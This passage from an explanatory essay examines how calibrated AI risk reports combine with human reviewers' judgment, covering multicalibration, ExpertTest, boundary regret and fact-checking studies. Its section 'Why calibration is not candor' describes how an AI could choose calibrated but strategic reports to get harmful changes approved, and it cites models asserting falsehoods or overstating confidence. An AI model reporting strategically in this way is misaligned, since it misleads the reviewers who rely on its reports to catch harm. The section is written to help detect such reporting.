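A reviewer who can tell the groups apart improves on the report even if she can't answer any of the questions herself. If she has time to check 200 answers, she can catch every error, whereas she would catch only about 20 by checking 200 at random.

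Some questions in Sánchez's test need two linked look-ups and others need five, a difference that a person could recognize. With the full folder, Claude Fable 5 was right every time on the two-step questions and 71% of the time on the five-step ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 92% to 38%. Sánchez reports that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. The percentages are rough because there were only seven different five-step questions, each asked three times. Still, a reviewer could get some idea of how likely an answer is to be right by counting the documents behind it.

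One remedy is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). An AI is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, in every group, a share *r* of the cases it reports with confidence *r* turn out true. The groups may overlap, as when a change comes from the payments team, lacks tests and touches the database. The paper proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

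The amount of data usually limits how many groups can be checked. Checking ten teams at four report levels, with 300 cases for each team at each level, already takes 12,000 cases. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so a reviewer who notices an unlisted group for which the AI's stated confidence is less reliable can still add something.

### Calibration with respect to the reviewer's confidence

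The most useful groups in which to check calibration may be those defined by the reviewer's own opinion. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even when the AI is calibrated and the reviewer has sound instincts, it can be impossible to combine them well under the natural rule of treating a higher report, or more worry from the reviewer, as more reason to block.

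Suppose the company records whether the reviewer was worried about each change before she saw the report. Its 20% and 50% rows might then split like this:

| AI's report | Reviewer | Changes | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not worried | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 20% | Worried | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 50% | Not worried | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 50% | Worried | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, and the reviewer's worry is informative, since 53% of the changes that worried her were harmful, compared with 16% of the others. But among the changes that worried her, those the AI rated at 50% were harmful less often than those it rated at 20%. Perhaps changes that get a high rating and also worry the reviewer are so obviously risky that their authors tested them especially carefully. If the company blocks any change with more than a 50% chance of harm, the best policy is to block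 the two middle rows and approve the other two, which a reviewer who always treats a higher number as a worse sign would never do.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibrating the AI with respect to the reviewer's confidence is enough to remove the problem. Software takes her initial opinion and the AI's report, looks up the matching row, and shows her the number in the last column. A higher number now always means more danger. The number already accounts for her worry, so she shouldn't adjust for it again. This method requires her to give her opinion first. It also needs separate calibration data for each level of her confidence, so collecting the data takes as long as the rarest level requires.

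One study compared four existing datasets in which people judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities, and incomes with help from an AI. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where their confidence was most closely aligned with the AI's. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that gave all 703 participants the same task. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's probability. The AI was exactly calibrated by construction, but the researchers chose which cards people saw so that some groups' confidence fitted the AI's well and another group's fitted badly. This fit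 clearly mattered. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the well-fitting groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly fitting group. Multicalibrating the AI for the badly fitting group gained only about 2 points, so this repair has so far recovered only a small part of the loss.

### How well calibrated language models are

There are two common ways to get a probability from a language model. One is to ask the model to state it, which gives verbal confidence. The other is to read off the probability the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of text, in its answer. Many commercial models offer only the first.

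An AI's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, then asked them separately whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, against 0.62 to 0.80 for recalibrated token probabilities. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also tracked the later choice more closely than correctness. Anthropic noted something similar in Claude Opus 5, reporting "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it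 was unsure of.

Token probabilities can also be unreliable. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers fixed and changed only the text that preceded them when computing token probabilities. The average probability for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed which method looked better calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads an estimate of accuracy from the model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence to match it. This lowers the calibration error but requires access to the model's internals.

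Models also round heavily. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" about two thirds of the time and was right in 79% of those cases. GPT-5.2 most often answered "95" and was right in 85% of those cases. A company can't set a fine threshold with such coarse answers, because raising it from 96% to 98% may change nothing, while raising it past 95% may send nearly half the cases to review. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

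Training is partly why a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits doubt. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has the same flaw. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that after such training, the calibration error of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on competition mathematics.

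Developers can also train models directly for calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a method that improves both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training reduced the calibration error of one confidence measure from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training data. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still higher than the 17.6 points measured on familiar questions before the extra training.

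Agents, which work through a task in many steps, tend to overestimate their chances of success. Besides GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Seeing the finished work did not clearly help. In one case, an agent that had read only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another agent read the completed patch, found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Asking the agents to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

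Some models are much more overconfident than others. On two sets of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident on long specialized tasks, but less so when they had more information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but should not be treated as a probability until somebody recalibrates it. That seems the right default for any language model a company has not audited on its own cases.

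### Why calibration is not candor

An AI can pass every test so far and still choose its reports to get a particular decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows how with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but can't lie about the results, and the judge knows which kind was run.

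An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30 defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that flags all 30 of the guilty and also 30 of the 70 innocent:

| Result | Defendants | Guilty | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Cleared | 40 | 0 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge now convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although everyone knows that only 30 are guilty. The judge correctly believes that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 50%, so nobody has deceived the judge. But convicting the 60 flagged defendants produces 30 wrong verdicts, the same number as acquitting everybody, so the information doesn't help the judge.

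The same thing could happen in software review if training had rewarded an AI for getting changes approved. Suppose a company has 1,000 payments changes to review, of which 200 are harmful, and it blocks any change that the AI says has more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that the AI can tell every harmful change from every harmless one. It could report 100% for 112 of the harmful changes and 9.9% for the other 88 and all 800 harmless ones. These reports are calibrated, because 88 of the 888 changes given 9.9% are harmful. The company approves all 888, and 88 of them cause failures that the AI could have prevented.

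*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration and alignment are separate properties, since a model may predict the consequences of an action accurately without acting as people would want. There is also some reason to test for candor, because Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than the company's recent models did.

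A calibration table can't reveal this kind of strategy, and the Brier score can only if the company knows how sharp the reports could have been. A reviewer might detect it if she can pick out some of the 88 harmful changes. A cluster of reports just below the threshold is also suspicious, though it can have innocent causes, including rounding. A better test is to tell the AI that the threshold is 10% for a random half of the cases and 5% for the rest. Candid reports will look the same in both halves, while strategic ones will cluster just below whichever threshold the AI was given.

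## Measuring what the reviewer adds

A company that trusts its AI's stated probabilities can test whether a reviewer improves on them. For each case in a random sample, it needs the AI's report, the outcome, and the judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the report. If her judgment helps predict the outcome among cases with the same report, she adds something.

### Collecting the data

Take 1,000 changes to which the AI gives a 20% chance of harm. The reviewer has to decide whether to approve them, so it is simpler here to say that the AI reports an 80% chance that each one is safe. Suppose she says yes or no to each change before seeing the report, and the company lets all 1,000 go live to find out what happens:

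| Reviewer's unaided judgment | Changes | Safe | Harmful | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 800 | 680 | 120 | 85% |
| No | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All changes reported at 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The AI is calibrated, but the reviewer knows something that its report does not reflect. Careless data collection could easily have hidden the reviewer's extra knowledge, or produced the same pattern from a reviewer who knows nothing beyond the report.

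The reviewer should judge changes as they arrive, because much of her private evidence is about what is happening at the time. Ines knew about the database move because it was happening that night. Last year's changes would be easier to use, since the company already knows how they turned out, but the reviewer would lose much of that evidence. She may also remember which changes failed, which would make her seem more skilled than she is. Asking her for a probability as well as a yes or no helps, because "no" could mean 45% or 5%.

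Judgments that people make after seeing the report are a poor substitute for independent ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct initial assessment.

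This kind of blending makes a reviewer look more accurate than she is and hides what she knows. Suppose she privately thinks a change is 40% likely to be safe, sees the AI's 80%, and settles on 60%. If the company counts anything above 50% as a yes, it records a yes even though her own judgment was no. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes controls for AI systems that write and test software, recommends recording the reviewer's judgment first and tracking the share of decisions that have such a record.

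The company also needs outcomes for the changes she would have blocked. Statisticians call the lack of such outcomes the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the AI was right about loans it would have refused but human loan officers had approved, but no such records existed for loans the officers had refused and the AI would have approved. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known the problem as verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive test for only some patients.

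Missing outcomes can make a good AI look badly calibrated. If the company has outcomes only for the changes the reviewer approved, it will find that 85% of those the AI gave an 80% chance of being safe were safe, and may conclude that the AI is too pessimistic. Selecting cases by their report would not have this effect, but the reviewer selected them using knowledge that the report lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also discusses this complication. If nothing is known about the 200 blocked changes, the true share of safe changes could be anywhere from 68% to 88%.

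Following up a random share of the blocked changes, as in the calibration audit, solves this. A randomized trial can also measure what people add to the AI, but only if the AI decides a random share of cases by itself, which the company may be unwilling to allow when mistakes are serious. A trial in which people decide some cases with the AI's help and others without it measures what the AI adds to people instead. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure this difference exactly, even though refused cases have no outcomes, but can only put bounds on how the AI would do alone.

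Studies often judge accuracy against other people's opinions. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI had seen, and 8 used an independent source. In one experiment that checked images of human jaws against the tissue, a single X-ray film showed 16% of the disease. An AI and a dentist who both missed the rest would look very accurate if the standard were another dentist's reading of that film.

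In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two standards. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. By those labels, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. By the new grades, accuracy on the other 27 rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Having about half as many images explains part of the change, and the new graders often disagreed with one another. But the collection's labels may still have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because a student who copied one of the AI's mistakes could be marked correct if the labels contained the same mistake.

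The same thing can happen when a company treats its other reviewers' votes as the truth. If all the reviewers distrust changes written by contractors, each reviewer's judgment will help predict the others' votes, even if contractors' changes are as safe as anyone else's.

### Accuracy and override rates

The reviewer in the table correctly judges 680 safe changes and 80 harmful ones, so her accuracy is 76%. Approving every change would be right 80% of the time. If the company looked only at accuracy, it would drop her, even though she can separate safer changes from riskier ones in a way the AI can't.

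In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an example in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities and some noise. The algorithm receives only the first quantity and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be far more accurate than the expert, but no algorithm limited to the first quantity could provide the expert's information about the second.

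A reviewer can also become more accurate without adding anything to the AI's report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that an AI can improve by getting better at what its user already knows, which does little for the user. Likewise, a course in reading code might raise Tom's score without teaching him anything the AI's report leaves out.

Companies often look at how frequently reviewers override the AI, because they already have the logs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing this rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that somebody who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing. But the two rates can match even when many of the overrides are wrong. In the table, one in five of the changes that the AI considers probably safe is harmful, and the reviewer refuses one in five, yet 120 of her 200 refusals are wrong. She could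 have had the same override rate by refusing 200 changes at random, without learning anything about them.

Never overriding can also be the right policy. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, the company should approve any change that is more than 50% likely to be safe. That includes the changes the reviewer dislikes, which are safe 60% of the time. A conscientious reviewer would therefore approve all 1,000 changes, and her log would look the same as that of someone who never opened a file.

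Other signs of diligence are no more reliable. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied six months of records from an AI bookkeeping system, covering 541,621 reviews by 483 people. They scored reviewers on how quickly they decided, how seldom they revised their own decisions and how consistent they were. Among reviewers with high scores, 68.8% of corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer reversed them, compared with 98.7% among those with low scores. Survival is also a flawed standard, since a wrong correction survives if nobody looks at it again. Still, the behavioral score seems unlikely to be a good guide to expertise if higher scores go with lower survival.

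### From information to decisions

Information theory gives one answer to how much the reviewer in the table knows. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, measured in bits, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a change that is 80% likely to be safe has 0.722. After the reviewer says yes, the uncertainty falls to *h*(0.85) = 0.610. After a no it rises to *h*(0.6) = 0.971, because she has made a fairly confident report less certain. The information gained is the original uncertainty minus the average of what remains:

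$$0.722 - (0.8 \times 0.610 + 0.2 \times 0.971) \approx 0.04 \text{ bits per case}$$

This is her marginal information, about 5% of the uncertainty that the AI left. Unlike her decision value, it doesn't depend on what the company does with the changes.

Suppose a right approval gains 3, a wrong one loses 7, and blocking gains and loses nothing. Approval is then worthwhile if the change is at least 70% likely to be safe. Without the reviewer, the company approves everything and makes 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.0 per case. With her, it blocks the 200 changes she dislikes. It avoids 80 losses of 7 and gives up 120 gains of 3, which leaves it better off by 560 − 360 = 200, or 0.2 per case. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

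| Approval threshold | Right approval | Wrong approval | AI alone, per case | With reviewer, per case | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 | −5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 70% | +3 | −7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | +2 | −8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | +1 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer provides the same 0.04 bits in every row. Whatever she says, the company approves everything when the threshold is 50% and blocks everything when it is 90%. She is useful only when the threshold lies between 60% and 85%, the two probabilities her answers can lead to. Her time also costs something, so even a value of 0.2 may not justify asking her.

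### Regression

Real reports take many values, so a company can't usually read the answer off one small table. The standard method is to fit a regression of the outcome on both the report and the judgment:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log\frac{r}{1-r} + cH$$

Here *p* is the probability that the change is safe, *r* is the report, now stated as a probability of safety, and *H* is 1 if the reviewer said yes and 0 if she said no. If the AI is calibrated and the reviewer adds nothing, *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0. The company fits the equation without *H* and then with it, and tests whether including *H* improves the fit to the outcomes by more than chance would explain.

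Medical researchers do the same when they ask whether a new blood marker improves on the predictors they already have. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) explains that this is a test of conditional independence, the condition under which a reviewer's opinion should not change the answer. The paper recommends a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the equations fitted with and without the marker.

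In the example, every report is 80%, so only the reviewer's judgment matters. The odds of safety are 17 to 3 after a yes and 3 to 2 after a no, a difference of a factor of 3.8. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 55, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This statistic equals the information gain in bits per case multiplied by the number of cases and by 1.39 (twice the natural logarithm of 2).

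Many researchers instead test whether adding the new predictor raises the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. Vickers and colleagues show that this test is much less likely than the likelihood-ratio test to detect a useful predictor. In one of their simulations, with 500 patients, the likelihood-ratio test detected one about 60% of the time and the AUROC comparison about 10%.

Both versions of the equation need the same flexibility to correct the AI's calibration. Otherwise the reviewer can get credit for a correction that anyone could have made from past records. The simple equation can also miss the contribution of a reviewer like the one in the earlier table, whose worry was a bad sign when the AI reported 20% and a good sign when it reported 50%. Adding a term for *H* multiplied by the log-odds of the report allows for that. A regression can detect only the kinds of pattern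 its equation can represent, and a significant *c* doesn't show whether any decision would change.

### ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues' ExpertTest needs no equation. It uses the fact that, if two cases look identical to the AI and the reviewer knows nothing more about them, it is a matter of luck which of her two judgments went with which case. The procedure is:

1. Pair up cases that are as similar as possible in the information available to the AI.
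2. Calculate the reviewer's loss on these pairs, for example the number of wrong judgments.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap her two judgments, then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped data give a loss as low as the real one. If this is rare, she was probably using information that the AI lacked.

An important special case in the paper treats the AI's prediction as the only input, so two cases match if they have the same report. In the example, all 1,000 changes match, so the company can pair them at random. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two changes had different judgments and different outcomes. In about 54 of 500 random pairs, the reviewer will have said yes to the safe change and no to the harmful one, so swapping adds errors. In about 14, the reviewer will have done the reverse,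 so swapping removes errors. If the reviewer knew nothing beyond the report, the two numbers would be about equal, and a split as uneven as 54 to 14 would occur about once in a million tries.

Matching on the report tests whether the reviewer adds to this AI, while matching on everything the AI read tests whether she has information that no algorithm could get from the same material. Tom, who spots a hidden dependency in code that the AI also read, could pass the first test but should fail the second, so a better AI might make him unnecessary. Ines would pass both, and the company would have to tell the AI about the database to replace her. Alur and colleagues applied the second test to emergency-room doctors and found that the doctors used information that a standard risk score lacked.

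For software, the stricter test is usually impractical, because hardly any two changes have the same code. Approximate matches are risky, because if one change in a pair is slightly more alarming than the other, a reviewer who merely reads the code will seem to have private evidence. The guarantee in the paper weakens quickly as matches get worse. If the correct chance of a swap were 50.1% instead of 50% in each of 500 pairs, the guaranteed limit on false positives would rise by 39 percentage points. That is a worst-case figure, but it is a good reason to prefer exact matches. Matching on the report is much easier, because language models reuse a few round numbers.

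ExpertTest gives a p-value but does not measure how much the reviewer contributes. With yes-or-no judgments, its result also does not depend on how false alarms are weighted against misses. This is useful when people disagree about the weighting, but it means a company with a 50% threshold cannot use the test to establish that the reviewer is of no use to it.

It also assumes that the judgment has no effect on the outcome. If a reviewer quietly fixes a bug before approving a change, her approvals will correlate with safety because she made the changes safe. The fix is valuable, but it doesn't show that she could tell safe changes from harmful ones, so the company should record her judgment of the version the AI saw.

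*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test for people whose actions affect the outcome, using records from college advisers who help students at risk of dropping out. If an adviser gives effective help to students chosen at random, those students will do better than similar students who got no help. The adviser's choices will then predict the outcome even though the adviser knew nothing special about any student. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't show that people used expertise to choose whom to help. Passing the adapted test is necessary for such expertise but doesn't establish it.

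### Complementary information value

Putting a number on what the reviewer is worth requires a payoff for every combination of action and outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the complementary value of her judgment *H* over the AI's report *r* as

$$R(r, H) - R(r)$$

where *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision maker who has that information and knows from past cases what it implies.

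To estimate the complementary value, the company fits one model that predicts the outcome from the report and another that predicts it from both the report and the reviewer's judgment. For each case, it finds the best action under each model, then uses the true outcome to calculate what each action would have earned. The average difference in earnings is the estimate. In the example, this is 0 at a threshold of 50% and 0.2 at 70%, as before.

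Guo and colleagues advise testing the models on cases they were not fitted to and checking their calibration, since the method treats the models' predictions as correct probabilities. They also advise choosing a standard of truth that avoids the problem with votes. In their demonstration on chest X-rays, they used blood tests to decide whether a patient had a heart problem, so neither the AI nor the radiologists' reports had a built-in advantage.

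The result is an upper limit on what a company could gain, and people may gain much less. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 participants guessed house prices with help from one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the participants couldn't interpret, so its predictions contained more information that they lacked. Its complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other AI, but it reduced people's error only slightly more, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. A company can similarly waste a reviewer's information if it has no good method of combining that information with the report.

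The calculation also measures only what the reviewer put into her judgment. In the earlier example of the two services that must use the same format, the reviewer's "50%" would have a complementary value of zero. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) handles facts that matter only in combination by averaging each fact's value over all the combinations it could be part of, but this works only for recorded information.

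### Boundary regret

A single average doesn't tell a company which cases to send to the reviewer. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose a score for each case, which they call boundary regret. It is the cost of sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing what the reviewer thinks:

$$\text{boundary regret} = \text{best expected payoff} - \text{expected payoff of the AI-only action}$$

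The company calculates both payoffs with the probability it has after hearing her.

At a threshold of 70%, the AI-only action in the example is to approve. If the reviewer says yes, approving is still best, so the regret is 0. If she says no, the change is 60% likely to be safe, so approving it has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1. Blocking has a payoff of 0, so the regret is 1. She says no in a fifth of cases, so the average regret is 0.2, which equals her decision value.

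Shah and colleagues prove that this always holds, and a computer has checked the proof. The probabilities after hearing the reviewer average out to the probability before, so hearing her doesn't change the average payoff of sticking with the AI's action. Any gain must come from cases where hearing her makes another action better. The average gain equals Guo and colleagues' complementary value.

They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an existing AI classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist had judged the images for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, which gives 25 combinations of reader and task. Shah and colleagues used 30% of the images to adjust the AI's calibration and the rest for the comparison. For each image they estimated how much the radiologist's judgment improved the prediction, and how much boundary regret it produced. Then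 they calculated how closely the two went together across images, under three sets of payoffs:

| Payoffs | Threshold for calling the condition present | Average correlation | Combinations with any boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error equally bad | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Misses five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| False alarms five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

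When the errors were equally bad, the images on which a radiologist improved the prediction were often those on which the decision changed. With the other payoffs, the same AI, radiologists and images gave a slightly negative correlation (−0.112). Shah and colleagues call this an inversion, but "disappearance" seems a better word. The negative figure comes from only seven combinations, and in a larger check with 240 combinations the median was +0.196.

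The right-hand column, which uses a threshold of 5/6, is stronger evidence. In 18 of the 25 combinations, no image had any boundary regret. Even among the 10% of images on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed most, 97.4% had none. The AI rarely gave a probability near 5/6, so the radiologist's opinion rarely moved the probability across the threshold.

The next experiment asked which images to send to a radiologist if there is time to review only some of them. The score has to predict what the radiologist will say, since nobody has asked yet. These are the average gains per image, compared with no review, when the radiologist sees 10% of the images:

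| How to choose the images | Errors equally bad | Misses worse | False alarms worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.0883 | 0.0999 | 0.0025 |
| AI's probability closest to the threshold | 0.0743 | 0.0965 | 0.0031 |
| Largest expected improvement in prediction | 0.0455 | 0.0610 | 0.0000 |
| At random | 0.0392 | 0.0534 | 0.0007 |

Choosing the images on which the radiologist was expected to be most informative did little better than choosing at random. Boundary regret did best when misses and false alarms were equally bad, beating the closest-to-threshold rule in 24 of the 25 combinations and tying in the other. When misses were worse, the two rules tied in 22 combinations. The closest-to-threshold rule needs no data about the reviewer, so a company could sensibly start with it.

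Gains this large probably don't carry over to a well-calibrated AI. When all errors counted as equally bad, reviewing half the images raised the share of correct decisions by 33 percentage points, so the AI alone must have been wrong on at least 33% of the images. Shah and colleagues had adjusted its calibration by scaling all its log-odds by one factor, which can't fix probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The model that included the radiologist's judgment could fix this, so some of the radiologists' apparent contribution may be recalibration. Each radiologist was also compared with the majority vote of the other four, so errors that radiologists share would count as knowledge. The data also lacked private evidence that a radiologist might have in a hospital, such as a conversation with the patient.

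Boundary regret is sensitive to errors in the probabilities used to calculate it. In a simulation, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the odds in the AI's reports by about 2.7. Boundary regret then indicated a benefit from review in about half of the cases where there was none. The calibration audit therefore has to come first.

The payoffs matter just as much. When misses were five times as bad as other errors but the researchers ranked images as if all errors were equally bad, they picked entirely different images for any review budget up to 20%, and got worse results. The method also assumes a fixed set of possible actions. If a reviewer's doubt could lead the company to run another test before deciding, the calculation will undervalue the reviewer unless it includes that option.

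### When a test finds nothing

A reviewer may add something even if a company finds no significant effect, because the sample may have been too small to detect it. With 50 changes in the same proportions as in the example, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 2.8, below the 3.84 needed for significance, even though the reviewer is just as good. In Vickers and colleagues' simulations with 500 patients, the likelihood-ratio test missed a weak but real marker about four times out of five.

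Private evidence is often rare, which makes it even harder to detect. If Ines knows something important about one change in a hundred, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten such changes, and her ordinary judgments on the other 990 may hide their effect. A test that pools all the company's reviewers could miss her contribution. But if the company tests each reviewer separately, about two out of 40 reviewers who add nothing will pass a test at the 5% level by luck.

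Estimating the reviewer's value and reporting the uncertainty is more useful. At a threshold of 70%, the 1,000 changes in the example give an estimate of 0.2 per case, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.34. With 100 changes, the interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.64, so obeying her might do harm or be worth three times the estimate. The company can compare the interval with the cost of her time per case. If the upper end is below that cost, her routine review is not worth paying for at the current threshold. If the interval includes the cost, the company can't yet tell whether her review is worth paying for and should collect more cases.

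Even a precise estimate near zero applies only to the judgment the reviewer gave and the kinds of cases in the sample. Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate, partly because there can be other reasons to want a person to decide.

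## What studies have found reviewers to add

The experiment closest to the case of a reviewer reading a calibrated report is about fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's probability for each one. The figures below come from the August 2026 version.

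### The fact-checking experiment

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and had no internet access. The researchers asked it whether each of 41,969 statements was true or false, recorded the probability it gave to "true", and recalibrated these probabilities against the known answers. 65% of the statements were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the AI's report and a link to a Google search, entered their own probability, and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each statement they put on the correct side of 50%, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. Before starting, they had to answer questions about what it means for an AI to be calibrated.

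The participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but each did better on different statements. When the AI's report was 50%, copying it would have been right half the time, while the participants were right on 62% of those statements. When the report was below 33% or above 69%, the participants did worse than if they had copied it.

The researchers used this pattern to design five ways of dividing the work. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each:

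| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three rounded reports (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's report | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's report | 74.9% |
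| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |

Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people. The better version beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, so people added something on the uncertain statements. Showing them the AI's report gained only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so they added almost as much without it. Selective automation also cut the human time per statement, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20.

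### Why people added so little to confident reports

People might also have known something useful about the cases where the AI was confident, but used it badly. To test this, the researchers built a statistical model that learned from the data how best to combine the AI's report with the person's final probability. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation, which ignores people's answers on the confident cases. On those cases, the model's accuracy was indistinguishable from the AI's, but it would have been higher if people's answers had contained anything that should change the decision.

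That doesn't mean people knew nothing about them. Suppose the AI gives 100 statements an 80% chance of being true. A person judges each one independently of the AI, and is right 60% of the time whether the statement is true or false:

| Person's judgment | Statements | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 56 | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| "False" | 44 | 32 | 12 | 73% |

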